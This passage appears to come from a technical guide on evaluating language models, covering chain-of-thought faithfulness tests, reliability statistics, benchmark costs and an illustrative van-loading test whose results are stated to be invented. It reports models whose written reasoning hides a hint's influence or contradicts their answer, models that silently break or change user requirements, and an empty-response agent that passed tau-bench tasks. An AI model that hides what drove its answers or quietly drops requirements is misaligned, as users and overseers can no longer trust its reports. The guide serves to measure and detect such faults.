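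Accuracy alone can fail to show whether a model calculated an answer or copied a hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time mostly levelled off near 75% accuracy. They could have reached that score by copying the hints, so a tester needs wrong hints to tell the difference.

### Editing the reasoning

A hint test doesn't show whether the steps a model writes have any effect on its answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. They found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

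Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted steps into the reasoning of six open models. One kind of step changed the labels of the answer options, so that A became B and B became C. A model could respond faithfully by correcting the step and keeping its original conclusion, or by adopting the new labels and changing its conclusion to match. On graduate-level science questions, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 45.5% to 58.1%. QwQ-32B responded faithfully to 68.8% of relabelling steps phrased as second thoughts, but to only 40.4% of those phrased as ordinary continuations.

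*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested models on 7,186 items in seven subjects by starting their reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and letting them continue. To count as faithful, a model must explain any change of position, and the inserted argument must change the position of either its later reasoning or its answer compared with an undisturbed run. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest faithfulness score (73.3%) and Magistral-Small the lowest (26.1%).

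Because the formula requires the argument to change something, it counts a result as unfaithful when a model identifies the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer. Xiong and colleagues would count that result as faithful. This difference affects two of the paper's main findings. Scores were lowest in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and MiMo-7B's score fell from 60.1% to 46.3% when its developers added reinforcement learning to its supervised training. In both subjects, and for MiMo-7B after reinforcement learning, most of the unfaithful results occurred because the argument had no effect. Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may therefore be successful self-correction, so a tester should count explained corrections separately.

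### Checking consistency from a transcript

A tester can check whether the reasoning and answer agree even in a conversation that has already taken place, when it is too late to add a hint. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each response and had a judge decide which option the remaining text supported. The judge's choice differed from the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English responses and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones, depending on the model. These rates are rough, because the researchers translated the Korean responses into English before judging them, and the judge matched the human consensus on only 62.5% of 24 test cases. They also left out responses for which the judge didn't choose an option, although reasoning that supports no option is inconsistent by their definition.

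*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge to sort inconsistencies into six subtypes. The judge checks the subtypes in the order listed in the table and assigns the first that fits. Recall for each subtype is the share of its cases that the judge labelled correctly.

| Subtype | What is wrong | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | 80% |
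| Contradictory reasoning | The text argues for incompatible conclusions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The text is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The text concludes one thing and the answer is another | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores considerations that the text raised | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The text is too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

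These figures come from a benchmark of 60 transcripts, of which 15 are consistent, 32 contain one of the six faults, eight have no answer to assess and five are borderline. Santano made the faulty ones by editing real transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Overall precision was 96% and recall 71%. The judge labelled every consistent transcript correctly, and 94% of the transcripts it labelled consistent were. Most of its mistakes therefore seem to be about which fault a transcript contains rather than whether it contains one.

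Santano then scanned transcripts from existing safety tests. Between 0% and 26% contained inconsistencies, depending on the test and the model. In one convincing case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to identify which stage of its development a text came from. It ended its reasoning leaning towards "evaluation" but answered "pretraining".

Most of the flagged transcripts had absent or perfunctory reasoning, which is weaker evidence than reasoning that conflicts with the answer. In a published example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reasoning field is empty, so there is nothing for the answer to contradict. Gemini returns only a summary of its reasoning, so a thin text may reflect a brief summary rather than thin reasoning. Testers should report missing and thin reasoning separately from reasoning that conflicts with the answer.

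### Auditing without the right answer

In RAudit, a judge examines a model's reasoning without access to the correct answer. It scores whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the reasoning addresses alternatives, and whether the evidence is the right kind for the causal question. For example, a correlation alone can't show what an intervention would do. The judge then sends the model a critique, and the model answers again.

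Chang and Geng tested this on 500 school mathematics problems with wrong hints. The hints lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and a firmly worded audit raised it to 96.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.4% with the hints and rose to 98.0% with the audit.

The audit may be only part of the reason for these recoveries. In the example with the answer 50, the critique pointed out the contradiction but also told the model not to prioritise outside hints. That advice might have helped without any audit, and the experiment does not control for it. The judge also had access to the hint. In a politely worded audit, it suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have missed a fee that would explain the hinted figure, and Claude changed its correct answer of $9,500 to $11,403.

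On questions about cause and effect, models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. In 51 cases, no form of audit helped any of the five models. The reasoning in these cases was well structured and supported the answer, but both were wrong, so a test of consistency can't detect the errors.

### Bad reasoning that ends in a good answer

A model judging a solution may approve flawed reasoning because the final answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine reasoning models do this. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and either removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one, keeping the final answer the same. The models then graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

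All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions. But they varied widely in how many flawed solutions they marked down, from 25.2% for o1 to 51.6% for GPT-5 and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. When the answer was also wrong, every model marked down at least 97.4% of those solutions.

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions. The researchers emphasise that people grade almost as well as they solve, while models grade much worse than they solve. But people also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, so their selectivity was 0.58, compared with at least 0.74 for the best model, Claude Fable 5. The people were given only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones.

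Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. The circular solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that he has 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, partly for an equation that the solution doesn't contain. However, the solution does correctly check its answer by pointing out that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. People did little better than chance at noticing deleted steps.

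To test how much the final answer mattered, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final answer by one. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the altered solutions. The answer therefore affects the verdict, but this doesn't prove that a correct answer stops models from noticing flaws, because a grader that had overlooked the flaw should also reject the solution once its answer is wrong.

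Anyone who uses a judge to score validity should therefore include some flawed solutions with correct answers when validating the judge. Hiding the final answer, as Ovalle and colleagues did, may also help, although a judge can often infer it from the steps.

### What closed models allow

Many of these tests need the full reasoning text, and some also require the tester to write part of it, but closed models often support neither. According to Anthropic's documentation, users see a summary of the reasoning, never the raw text. Claude Fable 5 also returns an error if a user tries to write the start of its reply, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Santano had to drop GPT-5.4 because its default settings returned no reasoning, and the alternative was a summary.

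If a hint test uses a summary of the model's reasoning and the summary doesn't mention the hint, it is unclear whether the reasoning left out the hint's influence or the summary did. Even the model's own answer is a poor substitute for its reasoning. A keyword search of Young's data found mentions of the hint in 93.0% of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

Han and colleagues were not allowed to write in the model's turn, so they put the flawed argument in an earlier assistant message and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. But GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's, so the researchers left both results out of their comparison.

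Tests that change earlier messages can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the user edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. For some other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic applies this rule only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so the same test may work on one account and fail on another. An ordinary forked probe avoids the problem because it doesn't edit earlier messages.

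| Test | Can a tester use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|
| Comparing reports with actions and states | Yes, if the tester controls the tools and environment |
| Forked probe | Yes, if the earlier conversation stays unchanged |
| Scoring the steps of a written solution | Yes, but this measures the solution's validity, not its faithfulness |
| Adding a hint | Partly: the answer shows whether the hint had an effect, but a summary may omit the acknowledgement |
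| Consistency scan | Partly: it covers only the summary or the explanation in the answer |
| Editing the reasoning or planting an error in the model's reply | No, if the provider blocks writing in the model's turn |
| Reading or changing activations | No |

Reasoning text is still worth collecting. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that it can be useful evidence about a model's behaviour even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. If the dinner agent writes that it will skip the remaining labels, the tester knows to check the log for skipped labels.

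## Repeated runs, sample size and cost

An agent that reads every food label while planning one dinner may skip half of them when it plans the next. A single run can't reveal this, so testers often run each task several times. They can then estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a model attempts an item n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

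pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. With k = 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate, c/n.

If a model succeeds in five of six runs, its pass@1 is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. All 15 include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five consist entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

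Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead gives 48%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. The exact formula is right on average, but with six runs it can only give an item a pass^4 of 0%, 7%, 33% or 100%, so the score means little until the tester averages it over many items.

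Comparing pass^k with pass@k shows whether failures are occasional or systematic. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of self-restraint in analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, so it either succeeded every time or failed every time on each task. Two models can also differ on one score but not on another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version given further training. The trained version's pass@1 was 4 to 15 percentage points higher in each of five business settings, but its pass@5 and pass@20 were not clearly different. The training seems to have helped mainly on tasks that the original model could already solve some of the time.

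### Humanity's First Exam

A model can also answer one question correctly every time and fail a near copy of it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, test for this with families of four prompts. In one family, the model looks at pictures of colored lettering and has to name the color of the second letter of each word, the third letter, every vowel, or the second consonant. The family scores combine the scores of the four prompts:

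Family pass@4 = 1 − Π (1 − pass@4 of each prompt)

Family pass^4 = Π (pass^4 of each prompt)

If a model succeeds in all six runs on three of the prompts and in five of six on the fourth, its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. If it fails one run on each prompt, the score is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%, although 20 of its 24 runs succeeded. Its family pass@4 is 100% in both cases.

The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families. The prompts cover 20 simple skills, such as counting objects, reordering letters and reading charts. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The table shows the top five models and three others.

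| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
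| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 runs in a family (four runs of each of four prompts) had to succeed. Refusals count as failures. Without refusals and other runs that ended with no answer, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because their family pass@4 is at or near 100%. But that score requires only one success in 16 runs across four different prompts, so a model that could never solve three of the four would still score 100%. On single prompts, the pass@4 and pass^4 of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are only 0.4 points apart. Most of its failures are therefore on prompts that it gets wrong every time, which suggests that it lacks the ability to solve them. Across all the models,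 about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never solved, and half from inconsistency between runs.

Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, the judge that sorted the errors, was also one of the models tested, but the figure was similar, at 72%, with a second judge from Google. Some concentration in visual errors is expected because 58% of the prompts include a picture. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its family pass^4 fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

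### What selecting on past failures does

The benchmark contains only questions that some model had already failed. The researchers kept a family's first question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and kept each variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, which they probably get wrong less often.

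Testers also can't work out a model's ordinary failure rate from its score on questions selected because it failed them. Suppose a model gets 98% of 1,000 easy questions right, and a tester keeps every question the model fails at least once in four tries. If the model fails each question 2% of the time at random, the tester keeps about 78 questions, and the model will get about 98% of them right when it tries again. If the model always fails the same 20 questions, the tester keeps only those 20, and the model scores 0% on them.

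Selection can also distort a ranking. Each question had to be hard for seven models, which are not among the 18 ranked but come from the same developers: three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of their developer's older models, this mix favors OpenAI, whose models took three of the top four places. Answers from ranked models also influenced the later audit of the questions and which variant was dropped from each family. The published results don't show how large these effects are.

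The benchmark also provides almost no evidence on physical constraints. Its category for common sense and physical reasoning has only 16 prompts, in four families, so failing one family can lower a model's score in that category by 25 points.

### What a small sample can support

Even 25 items, the number in each category of StateTrack-Bench, leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model gets 22 of 25 right, or 88%. If p̂ is this share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is:

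[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 70% to 96%. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 75% to 101%, which includes an impossible score. If the model gets all 25 right, the familiar formula gives 100% to 100%, even though 25 items can't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval is 87% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

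Many benchmarks give no interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Comparing two models takes more items than most process tests have. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' true success rates and p̄ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs this many independent items:

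n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For true rates of 80% and 90%, n is about 199, and for 90% and 95% it is about 435. Testing both models on the same items can reduce these numbers, because items that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference between them. If only the better model passes 12% of the items and only the weaker one passes another 2%, about 108 shared items are enough to distinguish 80% from 90%.

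### Why runs and turns are not extra items

Running 20 tasks 20 times each produces 400 results, but not 400 independent items. If M is the number of tasks and N the number of runs per task, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is:

Variance = τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, the standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 results as independent gave 0.025, about 2.9 times too small. Even with unlimited runs on the same tasks, the standard error would have been about 0.071.

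A narrow interval can therefore be correct but cover only some of the variation in scores. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran an agent three times on 26 engineering tasks and reports a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the agent's score with the tasks held fixed. This interval covers the variation between runs on those 26 tasks, but an interval for other tasks of the same kind would have to be wider.

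Turns within one conversation are not independent for a similar reason. They share a topic, a set of constraints and a history, and a model that books the wrong date at turn 3 may repeat it at turns 4 to 10. If each conversation has m scored turns and ρ is the correlation between results in the same conversation, the effective sample size is:

Effective n = total turns / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 50 conversations of ten turns each, and the correlation between turns in the same conversation is 0.5, the 500 turns give about as much information as 91 independent items. The simplest remedy is to give each conversation one score. A tester who wants to keep the separate turns can calculate the interval by resampling whole conversations. When *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) resampled whole groups of related trials, its intervals for single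 models widened by a median factor of 4.1. Resampling needs a reasonable number of conversations.

### What a process test costs

Testers have to write more items than they can use. Kelly and colleagues started with 1,575 prompts in 315 families of five. They removed 320 prompts because fewer than three of four people had solved the family's first question, and another 575 after an audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and unfaithful variants. They then dropped one prompt from each remaining family, leaving 544. At that rate, a tester who needs 199 usable items should expect to write about 576.

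The human baseline for those families required 1,260 answers. At the median of 1.5 minutes each, that is about 32 hours of work, not counting the grading. People got 90.8% of the first questions in the final set right, so the questions are not trivial for them. If a person's mistakes were independent, they would get all four prompts in a family right only about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or more than once, so nobody knows whether a person would beat the models' 85.8%.

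Expert labels cost far more. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' attempts at 305 computer tasks, such as editing files across several programs. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 hours per task. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, they would cost more than $200,000. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues report that each olympiad proof took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review.

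Long conversations are expensive to run because the model usually processes the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a conversation of 20 turns takes 105,000 input tokens, and one of 40 turns takes 410,000. Doubling the length therefore nearly quadruples the input cost, unless the provider charges less for repeated text. *Risky-Bench* (2026) used about 100 million input and 50 million output tokens per model for 1,000 runs averaging 20 turns. It estimates the cost at $50 to $500 per model, but its own prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for the most expensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

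Repeated runs multiply these costs. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one programming benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, so six runs per task would cost over $13,000. However, a model that costs more to run doesn't necessarily perform much better. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol completed 74.8% of tasks at $9.56 each, and GPT-5.6-Luna completed 74.4% at $0.51 each.

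Grading usually costs less than running the agents, but can still be expensive. *LongSearchEval* (2026) estimates $1,812 for collecting its web-search runs, $677 for preparing rubrics and checking sources, and $454 for judging. A cheaper judge may be good enough. On OSWorld-Pro, one judge cost $249.60 for all the tasks and agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. Another cost $15.45 and agreed with them 91.2% of the time. Two people working separately agreed 95.6% of the time.

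### Leaked items and saturated tests

A benchmark also costs money after publication, because its prompts can end up in the training data of later models and may then need replacing. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept 432 private. To replace the published ones, they would need to write about 324 new candidates at the same survival rate. Keeping prompts private delays leaks but may not prevent them, since testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its provider.

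Generated items are much cheaper to replace than expert-written ones. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of generating at least 50 work tasks for each of 43 occupations at under $1,000 in total, or less than 50 cents per task. It estimates, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of expert-written tasks, cost at least $500,000, or about $380 per task. However, 1,000 problems generated from ten templates may provide little more information than ten independent items. A model can also learn the templates, so changing only the numbers in them doesn't produce a new test.

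Even a benchmark that never leaks can become saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) classed 29 of 60 text benchmarks as saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Private test sets showed no advantage, but the sample included only four, too few to rule out an advantage.

The researchers also found less saturation in larger benchmarks, partly because their formula divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by a standard error that shrinks as the benchmark grows. A larger benchmark therefore looks less saturated even when the gap is the same. The count of 29 also depends on their assumptions. They treated a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, and when they used the actual sizes instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same level on their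 five-level saturation scale.

Some recent process tests left models little room to improve from the start. When Zhu and Yuan introduced StateTrack-Bench, one of the seven models they tested scored 100% and three others scored above 95%. OSWorld-Pro is much harder, but its top five models score within three points of one another, and 305 tasks are probably too few to separate them reliably.

Stricter scoring can keep an easy test useful for longer. In Humanity's First Exam, the gap between the first and fifth models is 2.2 points on pass@1 and 11.9 points on family pass^4, more than five times as wide. The margins of error for those two models are only about three to four times as wide on family pass^4 as on pass@1, so the stricter score separates the models better. Stricter scoring would not help with a model that passed every run.

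## A worked design that measures all three abilities

Existing benchmarks rarely test more than one of the three abilities. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian et al., 2026) combines consistency across turns with physical constraints. Its 307 household tasks begin with no stated constraints. When a plan breaks a hidden constraint, such as the house having no iron, a simulated user reveals it and the model has to revise the plan. Judges also rate whether the plan is physically plausible, effective and safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan met every constraint on 91.2% of tasks, the highest rate among ten models, but met both the constraints and the judges' quality standard on only 34.5%. GPT-5's figures were 89.6% and 67.8%. FlexTravelBench, described in *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), also adds constraints turn by turn, but it scores only the final itinerary.

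The design below tests whether a model can check a finished plan, which neither benchmark tests. It also scores every turn. The design is an illustration, and its results are invented.

### The conversation

A user asks a model to plan the loading of a delivery van. The cargo space has three rows, with row 1 at the door, and each row has a left and a right side. Each of these six places can hold one item on the floor and another on top of it. An upright refrigerator fills both levels.

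| Turn | What the user says | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The van carries at most 800 kg. Load a refrigerator (70 kg, must stay upright), a washing machine (80 kg), a crate of tiles (210 kg) and a crate of tools (120 kg). | 480 kg |
| 2 | Add a glass tabletop (40 kg). Nothing may rest on it. | 520 kg |
| 3 | The washing machine is the first delivery, so it must be reachable from the door. | 520 kg |
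| 4 | Add a stove (150 kg), a chest of drawers (65 kg) and an armchair (55 kg). | 790 kg |
| 5 | The first delivery is now the stove, not the washing machine. | 790 kg |
| 6 | The refrigerator weighs 95 kg, not 70 kg. | 815 kg |
| 7 | The armchair's buyer has cancelled, so leave it out. | 760 kg |
| 8 | Give me the final plan and tell me whether it meets every requirement. | 760 kg |

At turn 6, the model should say that not everything fits. It may suggest leaving something out, but it must not drop an item without telling the user. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. When a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the problem and offered an alternative, while Qwen and Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. Asking a model how it usually behaves is a poor substitute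 for testing it, since the models' self-descriptions matched their most common behavior on only about half of the 23 traits measured.

The cancellation at turn 7 brings the load back under the limit. A model that still counts the refrigerator as 70 kg will calculate 735 kg instead of 760 kg, but its final plan can be valid anyway, so a test that scored only that plan would miss the mistake.

Each scenario has two other versions. In the feasible twin, the user corrects the refrigerator's mass to 75 kg, so the load is 795 kg and everything still fits. Without the twin, a model could do well at turn 6 by objecting to every correction. An existing benchmark, tau-bench, has this weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent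 based on GPT-4o did. The tasks it passed ask for changes that the airline forbids, so leaving the database alone counts as success.

The single-turn version puts everything that still applies at turn 6 into one message, with 95 kg as the refrigerator's only mass. If a model detects the overload in this version but not in the conversation, it can evidently add up the masses and compare the total with the limit.

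### The state record and the checker

The test program keeps its own record of the state. For each mass and requirement, it stores the current value, the turn that set it and any value it replaced. After turn 7, for example, the refrigerator's entry reads "95 kg, turn 6, replaces 70 kg". The old value helps the tester recognise a total of 735 kg as a sign that the model used 70 kg instead of 95 kg.

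In every turn, the model returns a row, side, level and orientation for each item, or marks it "not loaded". It also gives the total mass of the order, states whether everything fits, and writes a short message to the user. The format is the same throughout so that it doesn't give away turn 6. A turn is valid if the answer meets these conditions:

- Every item in the current order appears exactly once.
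- The loaded items weigh no more than 800 kg, using the masses in the record.
- The refrigerator is upright.
- Nothing rests on the glass.
- Nothing is on top of the first delivery or between it and the door.
- No two items share a space, and every item on the upper level has another item under it.
- If everything can fit, the plan loads everything. If not, the answer says so.

A solver determines whether everything can fit, and the checker accepts any arrangement that meets the conditions. The checker scores the stated total separately, because a plan can be valid even if the total is wrong. The user never mentions that objects need support or can't share a space, so the task tests whether the model respects these constraints without being told. The van prompt should tell the model to ignore other practical limits, such as crush-sensitive boxes and axle weight limits, or a cautious model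 might reject a plan for a good reason that the checker doesn't recognise. *PackingGPT* (2026), which describes a system for loading real furniture, lists both among the constraints it doesn't yet cover.

A program can produce many scenarios by varying the items, the masses and the fact that changes. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates each task's instructions, starting state, reference solution and checker from a single specification, so that all four describe the same task. An error in the specification would still affect all four. About 40 hours of work with experts produced 29 patterns, from which the program made 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks. The wording should vary too, as in *SEQUOR* (2026), which has several phrasings for adding and cancelling rules.

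### The probes and the audit

After turn 7, the tester makes two copies of the conversation for forked probes. In one, the user asks what the refrigerator weighs, and in the other, whether the van could also take a 50 kg bench. The right answer about the bench is no, because the load would be 810 kg, but a model that uses the old mass will get 785 kg and say yes. In the feasible twin, the load would be 790 kg, so the right answer is yes.

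The audit has two parts. At turn 8, the model reports on its own plan, and the checker shows whether the report is right. In further copies of the conversation, the user supplies a finished plan and asks which requirements it breaks, if any. Half of these plans contain one planted error, such as a crate resting on the glass, and the rest contain none. The model scores a hit only if it names both the misplaced item and the broken requirement. Because the plans come in the user's message, this part doesn't test whether the model finds its own errors.

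### Invented results for two models

Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios four times on each model, which gives 200 conversations and 1,600 turns. The tester also runs the twin and the single-turn version 200 times each, and gives each model 100 faulty and 100 sound plans to audit.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Final plan valid | 180/200 (90%) | 180/200 (90%) |
| Turn validity | 1,404/1,600 (88%) | 1,412/1,600 (88%) |
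| Overload reported at turn 6 | 60/200 (30%) | 180/200 (90%) |
| Overload wrongly reported in the twin | 4/200 (2%) | 12/200 (6%) |
| Overload reported in the single-turn version | 184/200 (92%) | 186/200 (93%) |
| Drift in the other seven turns | 56/1,400 (4%) | 168/1,400 (12%) |
| Recalls the new mass | 196/200 (98%) | 188/200 (94%) |
| Uses the new mass | 70/200 (35%) | 176/200 (88%) |
| Audit hits | 80/100 (80%) | 84/100 (84%) |
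| Audit false alarms | 8/100 (8%) | 46/100 (46%) |
| pass^4 for the final plan | 45/50 (90%) | 30/50 (60%) |

The models score the same on final plans and almost the same on turn validity, but they fail at different turns. Of Model A's 196 invalid turns, 140 are at turn 6, compared with 20 of Model B's 188. The drift figures exclude turn 6 because the overload makes the record contradictory at that point.

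Model A almost always recalls the corrected mass but usually doesn't use it. It also reports the overload 92% of the time when it gets all the information in one message, so a better memory system or more practice at addition would probably not help much. Its developer could instead make it recalculate the total after every change, for instance with a tool.

Model B handles the correction well but breaks standing constraints three times as often. Its developer could run every plan through the checker and send back the faulty ones. The model's own audit would be a poor replacement for the checker because it rejects 46 of 100 sound plans. A table of hits alone would have put Model B slightly ahead.

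The repeated runs also suggest a different fix for each model. Model A's 20 invalid final plans all come from five scenarios that it fails every time, so its developer should look for what those scenarios have in common. Model B fails once in each of 20 scenarios, so asking it to try again whenever the checker rejects a plan should fix most of those failures.

Averaging the results would hide all of this. Model A averages 82% and Model B 79% across seven figures: final plans, turn validity, turns without drift, use of the new mass, audit hits, sound plans accepted and pass^4. If the tester adds the turn 6 result as an eighth figure, the averages become 75% and 80%, and the ranking reverses. A delivery company couldn't learn from either average that Model A usually fails to warn of an overloaded van.

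### The builder's decisions

A checker can score almost everything here because the model puts its plan into fixed fields. A judge is needed only for the message to the user, for example to decide whether it explains the overload clearly. Judges can be unstable even on simple comparisons. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded the same input twice, and on 47 it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer.

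Chen and colleagues limit the judge's role by having a language model extract evidence from the response and a program apply the pass criteria. When they changed the model that extracted the evidence, 92% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same. A language model could also write the checker, but the builder would have to test it carefully. The checkers that Zhang and colleagues' system generated for programming and command-line tasks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

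Natural errors may be too few to give a precise hit rate. Each invented model produced only 20 invalid final plans. If Model A noticed six of them in its turn 8 report, its hit rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. Planting errors provides enough cases, and the tester knows where they are, but they may be easier to spot than the mistakes models really make. A reasonable compromise is to copy the planted errors from invalid plans that models wrote during the pilot, and to report the natural errors separately.

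**Fixed or reactive user.** The van test uses fixed messages, so every model gets the same information in the same order. This works because a buyer could cancel an armchair whatever the model said at turn 6. But the user never answers a question or objects to a bad suggestion. Chen and colleagues ran the same 200 test cases both ways, and models passed 43.5% with fixed messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to their replies. They think the fixed messages made the requirements more explicit. A builder can use fixed messages for the main comparison and run a smaller sample with a reactive user to check whether the models show the same weaknesses.

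**Whether a violation voids a success.** Suppose 128 of Model A's 180 valid final plans came after it failed to report the overload at turn 6, compared with 16 of Model B's. If that failure voids a success, Model A scores 26% and Model B scores 82%. If any invalid turn voids a success, they might score 22% and 40%. Model B loses more under this rule because it often breaks a requirement in an earlier plan and corrects it later.

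Voiding a success for the missed overload makes sense, since the user might load the van and drive off. An early plan that the user replaced before loading anything probably did no harm, so the tester can report it as drift and still count the success. Model B's score is 82% or 40% depending on this rule, so the builder should choose the rule before seeing any results. Rana and Ivanov chose a middle course, in which an agent that breaks a constraint keeps partial credit for the constraints it met but gets none for the quality of its solution.

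### Running a pilot

A pilot doesn't need hundreds of scenarios. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough to detect large effects. For the van test, the builder could proceed as follows:

1. Ask two people to work through each scenario separately, using only what the model will see. If they disagree about the right response, rewrite the scenario.
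2. Give the checker answers whose correct verdicts are known. A valid plan should pass, and so should its mirror image with left and right swapped. An empty answer, a load of 801 kg and a plan with one crate moved onto the glass should all fail.
3. Remove one of the checker's conditions at a time. If no verdict changes, none of the sample answers tests that condition, so add one that does.
4. Run the checker three times on the same answers. The verdicts should never change.
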